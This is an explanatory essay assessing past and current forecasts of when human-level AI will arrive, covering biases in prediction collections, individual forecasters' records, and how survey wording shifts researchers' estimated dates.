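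AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* uses the differences between groups to estimate how large this effect could be. There is a gap of 18 years between the two groups of researchers, and one of several decades between AI researchers and everyone else. AI Impacts thought the effect was probably no larger than these gaps, since AGI researchers' knowledge or optimism about their own work could explain part of them. People outside the field may also be somewhat too pessimistic, because the optimists have left their group.

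People who expect AI soon also have more reason to say so in public. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons for this. Books and articles are meant to be interesting, and a close date is more alarming than one a century away. Suppose ten people write books about life in 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the other five may leave it out, in which case someone collecting predictions will find only the early dates.

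Collectors can make this worse by leaving out later or more skeptical predictions. Kurzweil once bet Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. The MIRI database counted Kurzweil's side as a prediction but not Kapor's. It also contained several estimates of 70 years from a group who had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The collectors recorded only the first answer.

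The database also left out people who thought AI was impossible, because they gave no date. Armstrong noticed that before the 1990s, nobody in it had predicted AI more than 50 years ahead. He wrote that in the early decades of computing, people were very willing to say that AI couldn't be built at all. More recent sceptics seemed more likely to say that it would take a century or two, so the dates reflect their doubts.

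Surveys offer a partial check on the effect of selective publication, because they also reach people who wouldn't publish a prediction. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people. Three surveys gave median dates that were later than those in the statements, by 7, 11 and 23 years. One gave a date two years earlier, and the other three gave about the same dates. From this comparison, AI Impacts guesses that selective publication adds less than a decade to the error. The comparison is rough, partly because it counts one set of interviews both as a survey and as public statements.

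Many of the people in the collection also knew one another. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 cleaned-up predictions came from three groups. Five were from the first AI scientists, and 18 were from futurists who had talked to each other since the 1990s, many of them on the same mailing lists. Another 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel carried out in 2011 and 2012. Most of those interviews appeared on LessWrong, which MIRI had created, and MIRI had also paid for the search. Muehlhauser thought that searchers who knew more people in machine learning might have found quite different predictions.

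Similar dates from 18 futurists who have talked to each other for years count as fewer than 18 independent pieces of evidence. The effects that skew public dates early are easier to correct for, at least in direction. Readers have reason to move an AGI researcher's public date later, but the data don't show by how much.

### Is "always 20 years away" a sign of error?

People often joke that AI has been 20 years away for decades. Armstrong and Sotala made the point more carefully by comparing 15 failed predictions, whose dates had already passed, with their whole collection. Forecasters in both groups had put AI about equally far in the future. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that recent forecasters were probably making the same mistakes as earlier ones.

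AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Short predictions fail sooner, so they make up a disproportionate share of the failures. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, thirty people predicted when AI would arrive, with ten choosing 10 years, ten choosing 20 and ten choosing 30. If AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2010, all thirty of the 10-year predictions have failed, but only twenty of the 20-year predictions and ten of the 30-year ones. For the whole collection to have the same mix of short and long predictions as the failures, the people predicting in 2010 would have to choose much shorter periods than earlier forecasters did. A match between the two therefore suggests that forecasters have changed.

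Comparing old predictions with new ones directly is a better test. AI Impacts found that people making predictions before and after 2000 expected AI to be about equally far away. The share who expected it within any given number of years never differed by more than about 15 percentage points between the two periods, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The six predictions from before 1980 were more optimistic. All six put AI closer than the overall median of 30 years away, which would happen about 1.6% of the time if each had an even chance of falling below the median. But most of the predictions in the collection were made within twenty years of one another, so they are weak evidence about how forecasts change over longer periods.

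Even if the predicted distance to AI really has stayed the same, the forecasters may have been reasonable. AI Impacts notes that some reasonable beliefs about the date of AI look the same after time has passed. The simplest is that AI has the same chance of arriving each year. If that chance is 3.4%, AI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, because 0.966 multiplied by itself 20 times is about 0.5. If ten years pass without AI and the yearly chance is still 3.4%, the median date is again 20 years away.

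This defence works only for predictions meant as probabilities. A physicist who says an atom has an even chance of decaying within 20 years isn't wrong if it lasts 30. But a physicist who says it will decay in 2020, and changes the date to 2040 once 2020 has passed, has made a failed prediction and should explain what went wrong. Most of the public predictions about AI didn't include probabilities, so it is often impossible to tell whether they were meant that way.

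The comparison with an atom also assumes that the forecaster knows the yearly chance. Physicists can measure it by watching many atoms of the same kind, but nobody can do that for AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 3.4%, which gives a median of 20 years, or 0.86%, which gives 80 years. Their overall median is about 37 years away. If AI doesn't come in the next 40 years, the lower rate looks more likely, because the chance of waiting that long was 71% at the lower rate and only 25% at the higher one. The forecaster should then give the higher rate a probability of about 26%, and their median should be about a further 55 years away.

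Someone who is unsure how hard AI is should predict a later date when nothing happens and an earlier one when researchers make more progress than expected. The two changes might cancel out and leave the forecast at 20 years away, but then the forecaster should be able to say what progress made up for the wait. If they can't, that is a reason to suspect they are repeating a familiar number rather than responding to evidence.

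## Personal guesses checked against what happened

Some founders of AI research predicted human-level AI by dates that have long passed. Herbert Simon, an economist who co-wrote some of the first AI programs, said in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky later disputed the quotation. Both guesses were specific enough to check, and both were wrong. No machine of 1978 came near an average person's general intelligence, and machines still can't do all human work in late 2026, more than forty years after Simon's deadline.

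The statistician I. J. Good was more careful. Around 1960, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 13 to 30 years. His guess assumed that someone would build one within the next century, which he thought more likely than not. So he expected the machine either by about 1990 or not until after about 2060, and many of today's forecasts fall between those dates. Even if current chatbots count as really useful artificial brains, his guess was about three decades too early.

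### Yudkowsky's early dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky's first guesses are unusually easy to check, because he posted them on public mailing lists whose archives survive. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, in 1996 he used the trend in computer hardware and a simple model of machines improving their own hardware to calculate that a singularity would come in 2021. In September 1999, in *Re: Singularity?*, he wrote that other AI researchers would need until 2020 if he wasn't running things, and that he'd like to have it done by 2005. By January 2001 his range was 2008 to 2025. In *Re: When Singularity?* (2002), he gave a range of 2005 to 2020, with 2008 to 2015 more likely.

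He later explained that his real guess was about 2008 to 2015, and that he got the wider range by moving both ends outward until the Singularity seemed unlikely to fall outside it. This added only three years at the start and five at the end.

In October 2001, he came closest to making a forecast that others could score. In *Re: Posthuman Politics*, he described a probability curve for the Singularity's arrival that peaked at 2008 to 2010 and fell below 5% at 2005 and 2020. He assumed a working Singularity Institute (later MIRI) and no nuclear war or similar upheaval. If he meant that less than 5% of the probability lay beyond each end, he gave the window at least 90%. Both conditions held, but the Singularity didn't come. A failed 90% forecast has a Brier score of 0.81, where lower is better, while someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

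In another message under the same heading, he guessed that the Singularity would come between 2005 and 2025 if nobody organised a drive for it, and he called projecting one in 2050 "absurd". He added, "If I'm wrong, I'm wrong." The period he gave ended with 2025.

Early in 2001, in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, he had given two reasons for moving his date closer: he had cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and nanotechnology, the engineering of materials atom by atom, had advanced much faster than he expected. Neither reason was about how long it would take to work out the software. By 2009 he thought software, rather than hardware, was most of the problem.

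Some of the dates people hold against Yudkowsky were never forecasts. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he set a target of 2010 for his own project, with 2005 preferable, and wrote that this was not the most likely date. He wanted to finish before someone developed more destructive technologies. When Kelly listed predicted dates for his essay on the Maes-Garreau point, he gave Yudkowsky's as 2005, the early end of a range. Kelly also gave 2004 for the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had spread his probability over the whole century and beyond.

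Yudkowsky has since disowned his early writing. He told readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, whose opinions he didn't share. That includes the posts of October 2001. He sent the email giving 2005 to 2020 three weeks after the cut-off, though he has also called 2002 and 2003 "iffy". The disavowal is good evidence that he no longer holds those views, but the forecast still failed. By the early 2010s his median was about 2035.

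*Futurist Thought and Singularity*, a web page that includes a gut-feeling estimate from around 1998, notes that people tend to postpone their Singularity dates in this way as time passes. The next case is an exception.

### Aaronson's "few thousand years"

Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008) that, if forced at gunpoint to guess, he would say that reaching human-level AI would be a slog of "many more centuries or millennia". He had worked on AI as a student, including on a team of football-playing robots, and thought the field was making plenty of exciting progress but had a very long way to go. He had learned from theoretical computer science, his own subject, that people can state a problem perfectly and still have no idea how far away a solution is.

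In a 2009 conversation with Yudkowsky, Aaronson's estimate became "a few thousand years". Aaronson said his uncertainty was in the exponent, so it might be hundreds of years or tens of thousands.

Yudkowsky replied that real uncertainty about the exponent leads to a much earlier date. Suppose someone thinks every order of magnitude is equally likely for the total time a task will take. If the task has already lasted *t* years, the chance that it will last beyond *T* years in total is *t*/*T*, so the median estimate is that it will take as long again as it has so far. AI research got its name at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, 53 years before the conversation, so the median would be 2062. Yudkowsky pointed out that this rule also gives an odd result, since if AI did take another 50 years, someone using the rule two days before it arrived would still put it about a century away.

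Aaronson said he hadn't meant the rule literally. Yudkowsky then suggested that the problem felt very hard to Aaronson, and that when asked for a number he had picked thousands of years because it sounded equally impressive, not because he had estimated the time. Aaronson said that was basically correct.

Aaronson's guess was about superintelligence, which nobody has built, so it can't yet be shown to be wrong. But he thinks it was a mistake, and wrote in *On being wrong about AI* (2023) that he should have taken more seriously the chance that AI would start to transform civilisation within a decade. In his defence, he said that hardly anyone had predicted what neural networks would do from about 2012 onwards, and that even with hindsight he knew of no principle that would have led him to predict it. Still, he had demanded proof only from people who expected dramatic change. Saying "for all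 I know, it might take thousands of years" felt to him like admitting ignorance, but in practice he was assuming that things would stay much as they were.

Yudkowsky made a similar criticism in a 2008 comment on *The Singularity Is Far*. He argued that if nobody knows how to build something, it will feel far away whether it is five years off or a hundred, so the feeling gives almost no information about the date.

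Since then Aaronson has used AI in his own research. In *The QMA Singularity* (2025), he described how OpenAI's GPT-5 suggested a function that he and his co-author needed for a proof. The first suggestions were wrong, and he had to explain why before he got a better one. He judged that AI almost certainly couldn't yet write a whole research paper that was correct and good, but could help someone who was stuck (quoted in Willison, 2025).

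Aaronson did better, though, on how powerful AI would arrive than on when. In 2009 he said he could believe in AI within 20 years if nine people in a basement could produce it with some mathematics, but he didn't expect that. He thought technological change usually came from a worldwide effort, and that people would see many intermediate stages first. Progress since then has come mostly from large organisations training ever larger neural networks in public view. According to Aaronson, Yudkowsky had expected someone to find a revolutionary key. Yet Yudkowsky's estimate in that conversation, one to ten decades and probably towards the lower end, looks far more reasonable now than Aaronson's. Someone can be roughly right about the date and wrong about how AI will arrive, so a reader can't safely assume that a forecaster who is right about one is right about the other.

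### Recent dates from company heads

Heads of AI companies have made predictions that could be checked within months. Elon Musk said in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025 (Gizmodo, *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, 2025). He didn't say how to measure this. In July 2025 a Google system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so AI already beat almost everyone on a narrow test of contest mathematics. But on an ordinary reading Musk's claim failed, because no model released by December was better than every person at intellectual work in general. In September, for example, Aaronson still had to correct an AI on quantum complexity theory.

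Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. By September, AI wasn't writing 90% of the world's code. He hadn't said whose code he meant, or whether to count lines that a programmer later rewrote. The share at a company that builds coding models can be much higher than the share across the economy, so a defender could choose a figure that makes the prediction look better. The length of the forecast also matters, because being a year late would be trivial for someone who guessed 2060, but would mean that a six-month forecast took three times as long as predicted.

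The most ambitious predictions from company heads and several much older guesses cannot be checked yet, but their dates will all pass within about seven years.

| Who | When | Guess | Comes due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 | End of 2027 |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | about 2011 | Even chance of human-level AI by 2028 | End of 2028 |
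| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | 2025 | AGI probably before President Trump's term ends | January 2029 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI in 2029 | End of 2029 |
| A LessWrong commenter | 2013–14 | A sudden leap to superintelligence, more likely than not, in the 2020s | End of 2029 |
| Vinge | 1993 | The Singularity between 2005 and 2030 | End of 2030 |
| Bostrom | 1997 | Superintelligence plausible in the first third of the century | 2033 |

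These seven entries don't show that forecasters agree. People who named earlier years have already dropped out, guesses as late as 2150 are seldom quoted, and the entries describe different events.

How much an outcome shows about a guess also depends on the probability the person gave. Legg gave even odds, so neither outcome in 2028 will show much about his judgement. Bostrom said in 2008 that he didn't put the chance of his date above 50%. Altman said only "probably", which could mean 55% or 95%.

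Vinge wrote in his essay on the Singularity that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005. Unlike most people who name a date, he also described what the world would look like if he were wrong. In a later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, he imagined elderly nerds in 2040 asking what had happened to the Singularity. In this "Age of Failed Dreams", as he called it, hardware stops improving and people have enormous databases but no software that can make sense of them.

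The LessWrong commenter had a more detailed argument than most. A design for a general AI called OpenCog Prime already existed on paper, and as a systems engineer he thought it could be built in about ten years with the resources then available. He extended that to 15 years to allow for the usual software delays, but still settled on 2025 because he expected more money to speed things up. Another participant thought OpenCog looked unpromising. 2025 passed without a leap to superintelligence, though his looser claim about the 2020s has three years left. If that claim comes true, the cause will almost certainly be large neural networks, which had little to do with his reasons for predicting it.

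People rarely give a date by which they think alignment will be solved. The nearest equivalent is a goal OpenAI set in 2023, to solve the main technical problems within four years.

### Why graders disagree about futurists

Grading all of a person's predictions is one way to avoid relying on isolated cases. People who have tried this with professional futurists have reached very different results, even when grading the same man.

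In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil graded the 147 predictions about 2009 that he had made in a book of the late 1990s. He counted 115 as entirely correct and another 12 as essentially correct, or 86% in all. He called 17 partially correct and three wrong. In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022), Dan Luu checked a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that an admirer had cited in support of the 86% figure. Luu put their accuracy at 7%.

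They were grading different lists, which may explain some of the gap. But Kurzweil also graded himself generously. He had predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboards, and marked this correct by counting music players and cameras as portable computers. He also marked correct his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be in common use, although he quoted analysts who expected one main type to reach only 6% of the chip market by 2015. He counted predictions that were a few years late as essentially correct, because he had made them for decades rather than single years.

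The grading rule can change a score a great deal. Suppose someone made ten predictions, of which one came true on time, three came true a few years late, three came true for a few unusual products, and three were plainly wrong. A strict grader would give 10%. A grader who forgives lateness would give 40%, and one who also counts the unusual products would give 70%.

The strict rule is the right one for AI dates, because the year is the whole claim in a guess like "2029". A few years' delay hardly matters to a reader who only wants to know whether a technology will ever exist. Dates can slip a long way, as Kurzweil's did when he predicted in 2001 that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to people's remaining lives every year, so that on average death would keep getting further away. He took the gain at the time to be "almost a half a year every year", but Luu found that it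 was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. By 2016, 15 years after the prediction, Kurzweil had pushed the date back 18 years, to 2029.

Peter Norvig, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, defended Kurzweil in a comment under Aaronson's 2023 post. He wrote that some of Kurzweil's predictions seemed wildly optimistic, but that many had come true and they had certainly been better than Norvig's own. Over time he had come to lean more towards Kurzweil. Kurzweil correctly predicted, for example, that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998.

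Luu graded other futurists just as harshly. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, so that he couldn't pick people whose records he already knew, and kept those whose predictions were old enough to check. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Others had been too vague to score. Luu thought these futurists applied a few big ideas, such as endless exponential growth, to every subject and rarely looked seriously at their past mistakes.

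Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, took a milder view in 2022, based on a review he had commissioned of serious predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The reviewers marked nearly half of Asimov's and Clarke's scorable predictions as correct, and about a third of Heinlein's. Karnofsky thought this was a fine record given how hard the task was.

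Part of the difference comes from who was being graded. People get onto a list of famous futurists partly by making sweeping claims about every subject, while these three novelists had scientific or engineering training and didn't make a living from forecasts. Luu chose his examples of good predictors from memory and admitted that this could bias the comparison. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50%, which Luu attributed to Yegge's deep knowledge of the industry. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mainly by betting against other people's extravagant predictions.

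Caplan's score also shows that a percentage of correct predictions is useful only with some measure of how surprising they were, because cautious predictions are usually right. Neither Luu's percentages nor Karnofsky's include such a measure. We also can't learn much from these percentages about dates for AI, because most of the predictions were about other things.

### Whether Yudkowsky's record should count against him

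By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) worried that people were taking this on trust. He thought readers should engage with Yudkowsky's arguments but give his estimate no more weight than one from any other clever person who had spent a long time on AI risk.

Garfinkel offered Yudkowsky's old predictions as evidence. One was the AI date. Another was his guess in 1999, when he was about 20, that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. He expected people to destroy humanity with it unless superintelligence came first. Garfinkel thought this closely resembled his later belief about AI, since both times Yudkowsky was far more confident than most people that a new technology would soon kill everyone.

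Garfinkel also criticised Yudkowsky's position in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement writing an AI that could then improve itself. When Hanson pressed him, he suggested that economic output might grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Hanson had put more weight on computing power and accumulated content, and Garfinkel argued that progress since then fits Hanson's view better. This example is less clear-cut, because the sudden jump Yudkowsky described could still happen.

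One of Yudkowsky's defenders reasonably pointed out that he had a low opinion of AI research in the 1990s and 2000s. If a field is small and its work is poor, it is less strange to think that a few talented outsiders could overtake it. That makes his hopes for his own team easier to understand, but it doesn't explain the date he predicted for nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky's present view also depends less on timing than his old one did. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argued that people can sometimes foresee a new technology but can almost never predict when it will arrive, at least until it is about two years away. Someone who believes this can still be certain that AI will be fatal whenever it arrives. Garfinkel's examples therefore count more against trusting Yudkowsky's confidence in general than against his specific reasons for expecting disaster.

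A bigger difficulty with the evidence, which Garfinkel acknowledged, is that he had gone looking for bad predictions. He said that a fuller survey would surely make Yudkowsky look better. A well-calibrated person who makes 20 claims at 90% confidence should expect two to be wrong, and a critic who reported only those two would make the person look badly calibrated. The mailing-list posts don't add much to the count, because Yudkowsky's ranges of 2008 to 2025, 2005 to 2020 and 2005 to 2025 were versions of one belief about one event and amount to roughly one miss.

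A single miss can still be informative if the forecaster was confident. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a forecaster's 90% claims come true 90% of the time or only 60% of the time. After one such claim fails, the probability of the 60% rate rises from 50% to 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 80%. This calculation can't be done for a date given without a probability, like Simon's.

Memorable successes mislead in the same way. If a hundred people each guess a different year of this century for the arrival of transformative AI, and it arrives this century, one of them will be exactly right. Journalists will ask that person how they knew, though the guess may have been luck.

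These problems weaken Garfinkel's evidence more than his advice. Anyone who places special trust in Yudkowsky's estimates would have to show that his record is unusually good, and a handful of cases is too few to show that either.

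## What surveys of researchers and forecasters report

In a survey, everyone on a list is asked the same question, including people who would never have volunteered a date. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published an early one in 1973, for which he asked 67 computer scientists when machines would have the intelligence of an adult human. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed people at an Oxford conference on machine intelligence in 2011, and Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. Bostrom later quoted a median of around 2040 to 2050, which *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) repeats.

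AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys, inviting researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the sample sizes of all four surveys, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the forecast dates from the first three. Researchers answered the fourth in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. The forecast dates given below for that survey come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu.

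The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the newest dates. They come from the institute's panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with top accuracy records in earlier forecasting tournaments).

| Survey | Asked in | Who answered | Milestone | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie | 1972 | 67 computer scientists | Adult human intelligence | About 2022 |
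| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2011 | 35 people at a conference | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | Machines that can do most jobs as well as an ordinary person | 2040–2050 |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | 352 AI researchers | HLMI | 2061 |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | 738 AI researchers | HLMI | 2060 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | HLMI | 2047 |
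| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | HLMI | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI experts | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Superforecasters | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |

All of these dates are for the arrival of AI. The AI Impacts surveys also asked how hard alignment is, but not when anyone will solve it.

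The 2026 panel's date is easy to misread because it is a forecast of when more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists, if they do so before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of that agreement, and then for the year if it happens. Its demanding definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost.

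The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100. If it does happen by then, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying the probabilities gives only a 40% overall chance of AGI by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8), which is halfway between the 50% and 75% points. Interpolating between 2050 and 2065 therefore puts the overall median year at about 2057.

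The panel's date is later than AI Impacts' latest figure, 2042 for HLMI, even though the panel answered 16 months after the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. This is odd because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers can do the non-physical ones, so the panel's kind of AGI should arrive by about the same year as HLMI. Panelists may be more doubtful than conference authors. They may also have thought that beating the 90th-percentile professional is harder than beating "human workers", or allowed extra years for companies to sell the system and for other panelists to agree.

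### How many answers become one date

AI Impacts calculated the 2047 date from its surveys by combining the respondents' estimates. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points to show how the probability rises over time, then averaged everybody's probabilities for each year. This average reaches 50% in 2047.

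Averaging the years themselves can be misleading because a few people enter enormous numbers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the raw answers from 2023. One question asked in how many years there would be an even chance of machines being able to do all occupations. The median answer was 70 years, and the mean was about 784,000.

Averaging probabilities avoids that problem, though it can hide how people disagree. Suppose five researchers put the chance of full automation by 2060 at 0%, 0%, 5%, 80% and 90%. The average is 35%, which is far from what any of them thinks, while the median is 5%. Adamczewski found a similar pattern in the real answers about occupations. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones. For 2080 and 2100, one cluster of answers was near zero and another was near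 100%. The averaged curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because the people who think full automation is very far away pull it down.

The curve-fitting also adds errors. The researchers used a gamma distribution, which has only two adjustable numbers and so usually can't pass through three points. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski used a more flexible curve, individual fits improved but the combined dates hardly changed. Taking the median probability for each year instead of the mean changed them much more, and he had very little confidence that either method was better.

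In 2023, the median answer put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 20 years away. The middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years, or from 2030 to 2073. For the automation of all occupations, the middle 70% ranged from 20 to 200 years. Graphs of the averages usually include a much narrower band, which shows only how precisely the survey measured the average view. Grace and colleagues point out that this band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people answered, not because their predictions had converged.

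### When all tasks are not all jobs

The most important result of these surveys is that the forecast date depends heavily on the question's wording. AI Impacts asked some people when HLMI would arrive and others when labour would be fully automated. The two definitions are the same except that the second says "every occupation" instead of "every task". AI Impacts told both groups to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

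In every survey, researchers' dates for when machines could do every task were decades apart from their dates for when machines could do every occupation. But an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able, or very nearly able, to do every occupation.

| Survey | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
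| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that people may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply. They also mention two other differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations question came after people had estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after they had named an existing job they thought would be among the last to go and said when it would go.

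The assumption about disruption can't explain much of the gap by itself. In 2023, the average estimate of the chance of HLMI by 2047 was 50%, while Adamczewski calculates that the average for full automation by 2051 was only 20%. If the two groups' answers differed only because of this assumption, both groups would have to expect at least a 60% chance of a disaster or stoppage big enough to prevent full automation before 2051. There is no sign that most AI researchers think the chance is anywhere near that high.

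The order of the questions seems a more promising explanation. Someone who has just tried to think of the hardest job to automate has a particular obstacle in mind, perhaps the dexterity surgery requires or a congregation's preference for a human priest. Someone asked about "every task" may instead think of the exercises researchers usually use to test AI. This would be anchoring, but nobody has tested it by asking the two questions in a different order.

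*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats the later date as the one that requires economic deployment as well as capability. But survey respondents were told that it did not require deployment. Some of them may have made the same mistake as the review, and in that case part of the gap between the two dates comes from misreading the question.

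### A year for each chance, or a chance for each year

AI Impacts also asked the question in two forms and assigned respondents to them at random. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of the milestone arriving would be 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half received fixed years and gave the chance that the milestone would arrive by then. Both are ways of asking for the same probability curve, so the two groups' answers should match.

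The two forms of the question produced different answers. When respondents were given fixed probabilities, their median estimate for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years. When they were given fixed years, the median chance of HLMI was 30% within 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. After the curve-fitting and averaging, the even-chance date was 17 years away for one group and 34 for the other. Both figures were shorter than the 37 years from the combined 2022 survey, so the form of the question can't account for the change between the surveys.

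The same thing happens with more ordinary milestones. The median person in the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of people put the 50% point at 2043 or earlier.

The fixed-probabilities question may produce earlier dates because it assumes the chance will eventually reach 90%, so a sceptic has to name a year. In the other version, a sceptic can answer 0% all three times, and at least 15% of those asked about HLMI within ten years answered 0%. This explanation is only a guess, but it suggests why neither version can be treated as the correct one.

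Some people were even less consistent about extinction. In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, one group of college graduates gave the risk of extinction from AI as a percentage. Another group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace and colleagues report that the two groups' answers differed by almost a factor of a million. AI researchers have more practice with numbers and may be less easily swayed, but they were clearly swayed too in AI Impacts' own surveys.

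Changing "tasks" to "occupations" moved the AI researchers' date by 69 years, so they evidently had no settled date and worked one out from whatever the question brought to mind. A larger survey can't fix this, because everyone in a group reads the same wording. With more than 800 answers to the fixed-probabilities question about HLMI, a fresh sample of the same researchers would probably give a median within a couple of years of the first.

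Adamczewski dealt with the inconsistency by combining both milestones and both forms of question, which gave a 50% chance by 2073. He found that people quoted the tasks result far more often than the occupations result, so most readers had seen only the earlier date. His figure includes both results, but if 2047 and 2116 come from two different ways of imagining the future, a date between them may reflect neither. He advised against quoting the middle year alone and preferred to give two points, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

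The researchers also estimated how far their own area of AI had come toward human-level performance since they started working in it. Extending that rate in a straight line gave a median of 19 more years, which is close to the 24 years from the HLMI question and far from the 93 years for occupations. This can't settle which is right, since progress may be much slower near the end, but it suggests that the HLMI date is roughly what researchers get when they think about progress in their own work.

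### How the answers move

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and another five years earlier by December 2024. (AI Impacts had announced the 2022 date as 2059 in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), before the journal paper gave 2060.) AI Impacts added four publication venues to the original two in 2023, but this didn't cause that year's change, since the answers of researchers from the original two were very similar to those of the full sample.

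OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two surveys, and people should change their forecasts when they learn something new. The dates for 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, also came forward, but much less, by one year on average. The two changes may still be consistent, because the wait for HLMI shrank by about a third. If the wait for a task that was six years away in 2022 shrank in the same proportion, its date would come forward by only about a year.

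Other changes are harder to defend. The forecast date for automating all occupations moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by 2023. It is difficult to think of anything researchers learned about AI before 2022 that should have delayed full automation by 28 years. Compared with 2016, the date for HLMI had moved earlier even though HLMI requires machines to do every task, and the dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in the first survey had moved later.

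Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, updates its forecasts continuously. In 2023 its median year for AGI was 2039, and in 2025 it was 2031, according to Grace and colleagues. Metaculus's question list from July 2026 shows October 2032 for the first general AI system. If these figures are for the same question, the date has moved more than a year later since 2025.

AI was improving quickly over the same period. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

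Forecasters can reasonably predict a later date for AGI even when test scores have risen. They may have expected even faster progress, or decided that these tests are weak evidence about the abilities AI still needs to become general. Or they may have kept thinking that AGI was six years away, which moves the date from 2031 to 2032 as a year passes, as with the "20 years away" predictions.

AI Impacts' 2042 estimate reflects what researchers thought in December 2024. It was already more than 18 months old when it appeared, and the estimate in the same series had recently moved by 13 years in less time than that.

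### Who gets asked, and who replies

AI Impacts writes to every author it can find from its chosen conferences and one journal. Grace explains in *FAQ* that the 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts paid respondents $50 and sent several reminders to people who didn't reply, to encourage responses from those with no particular interest in the subject.

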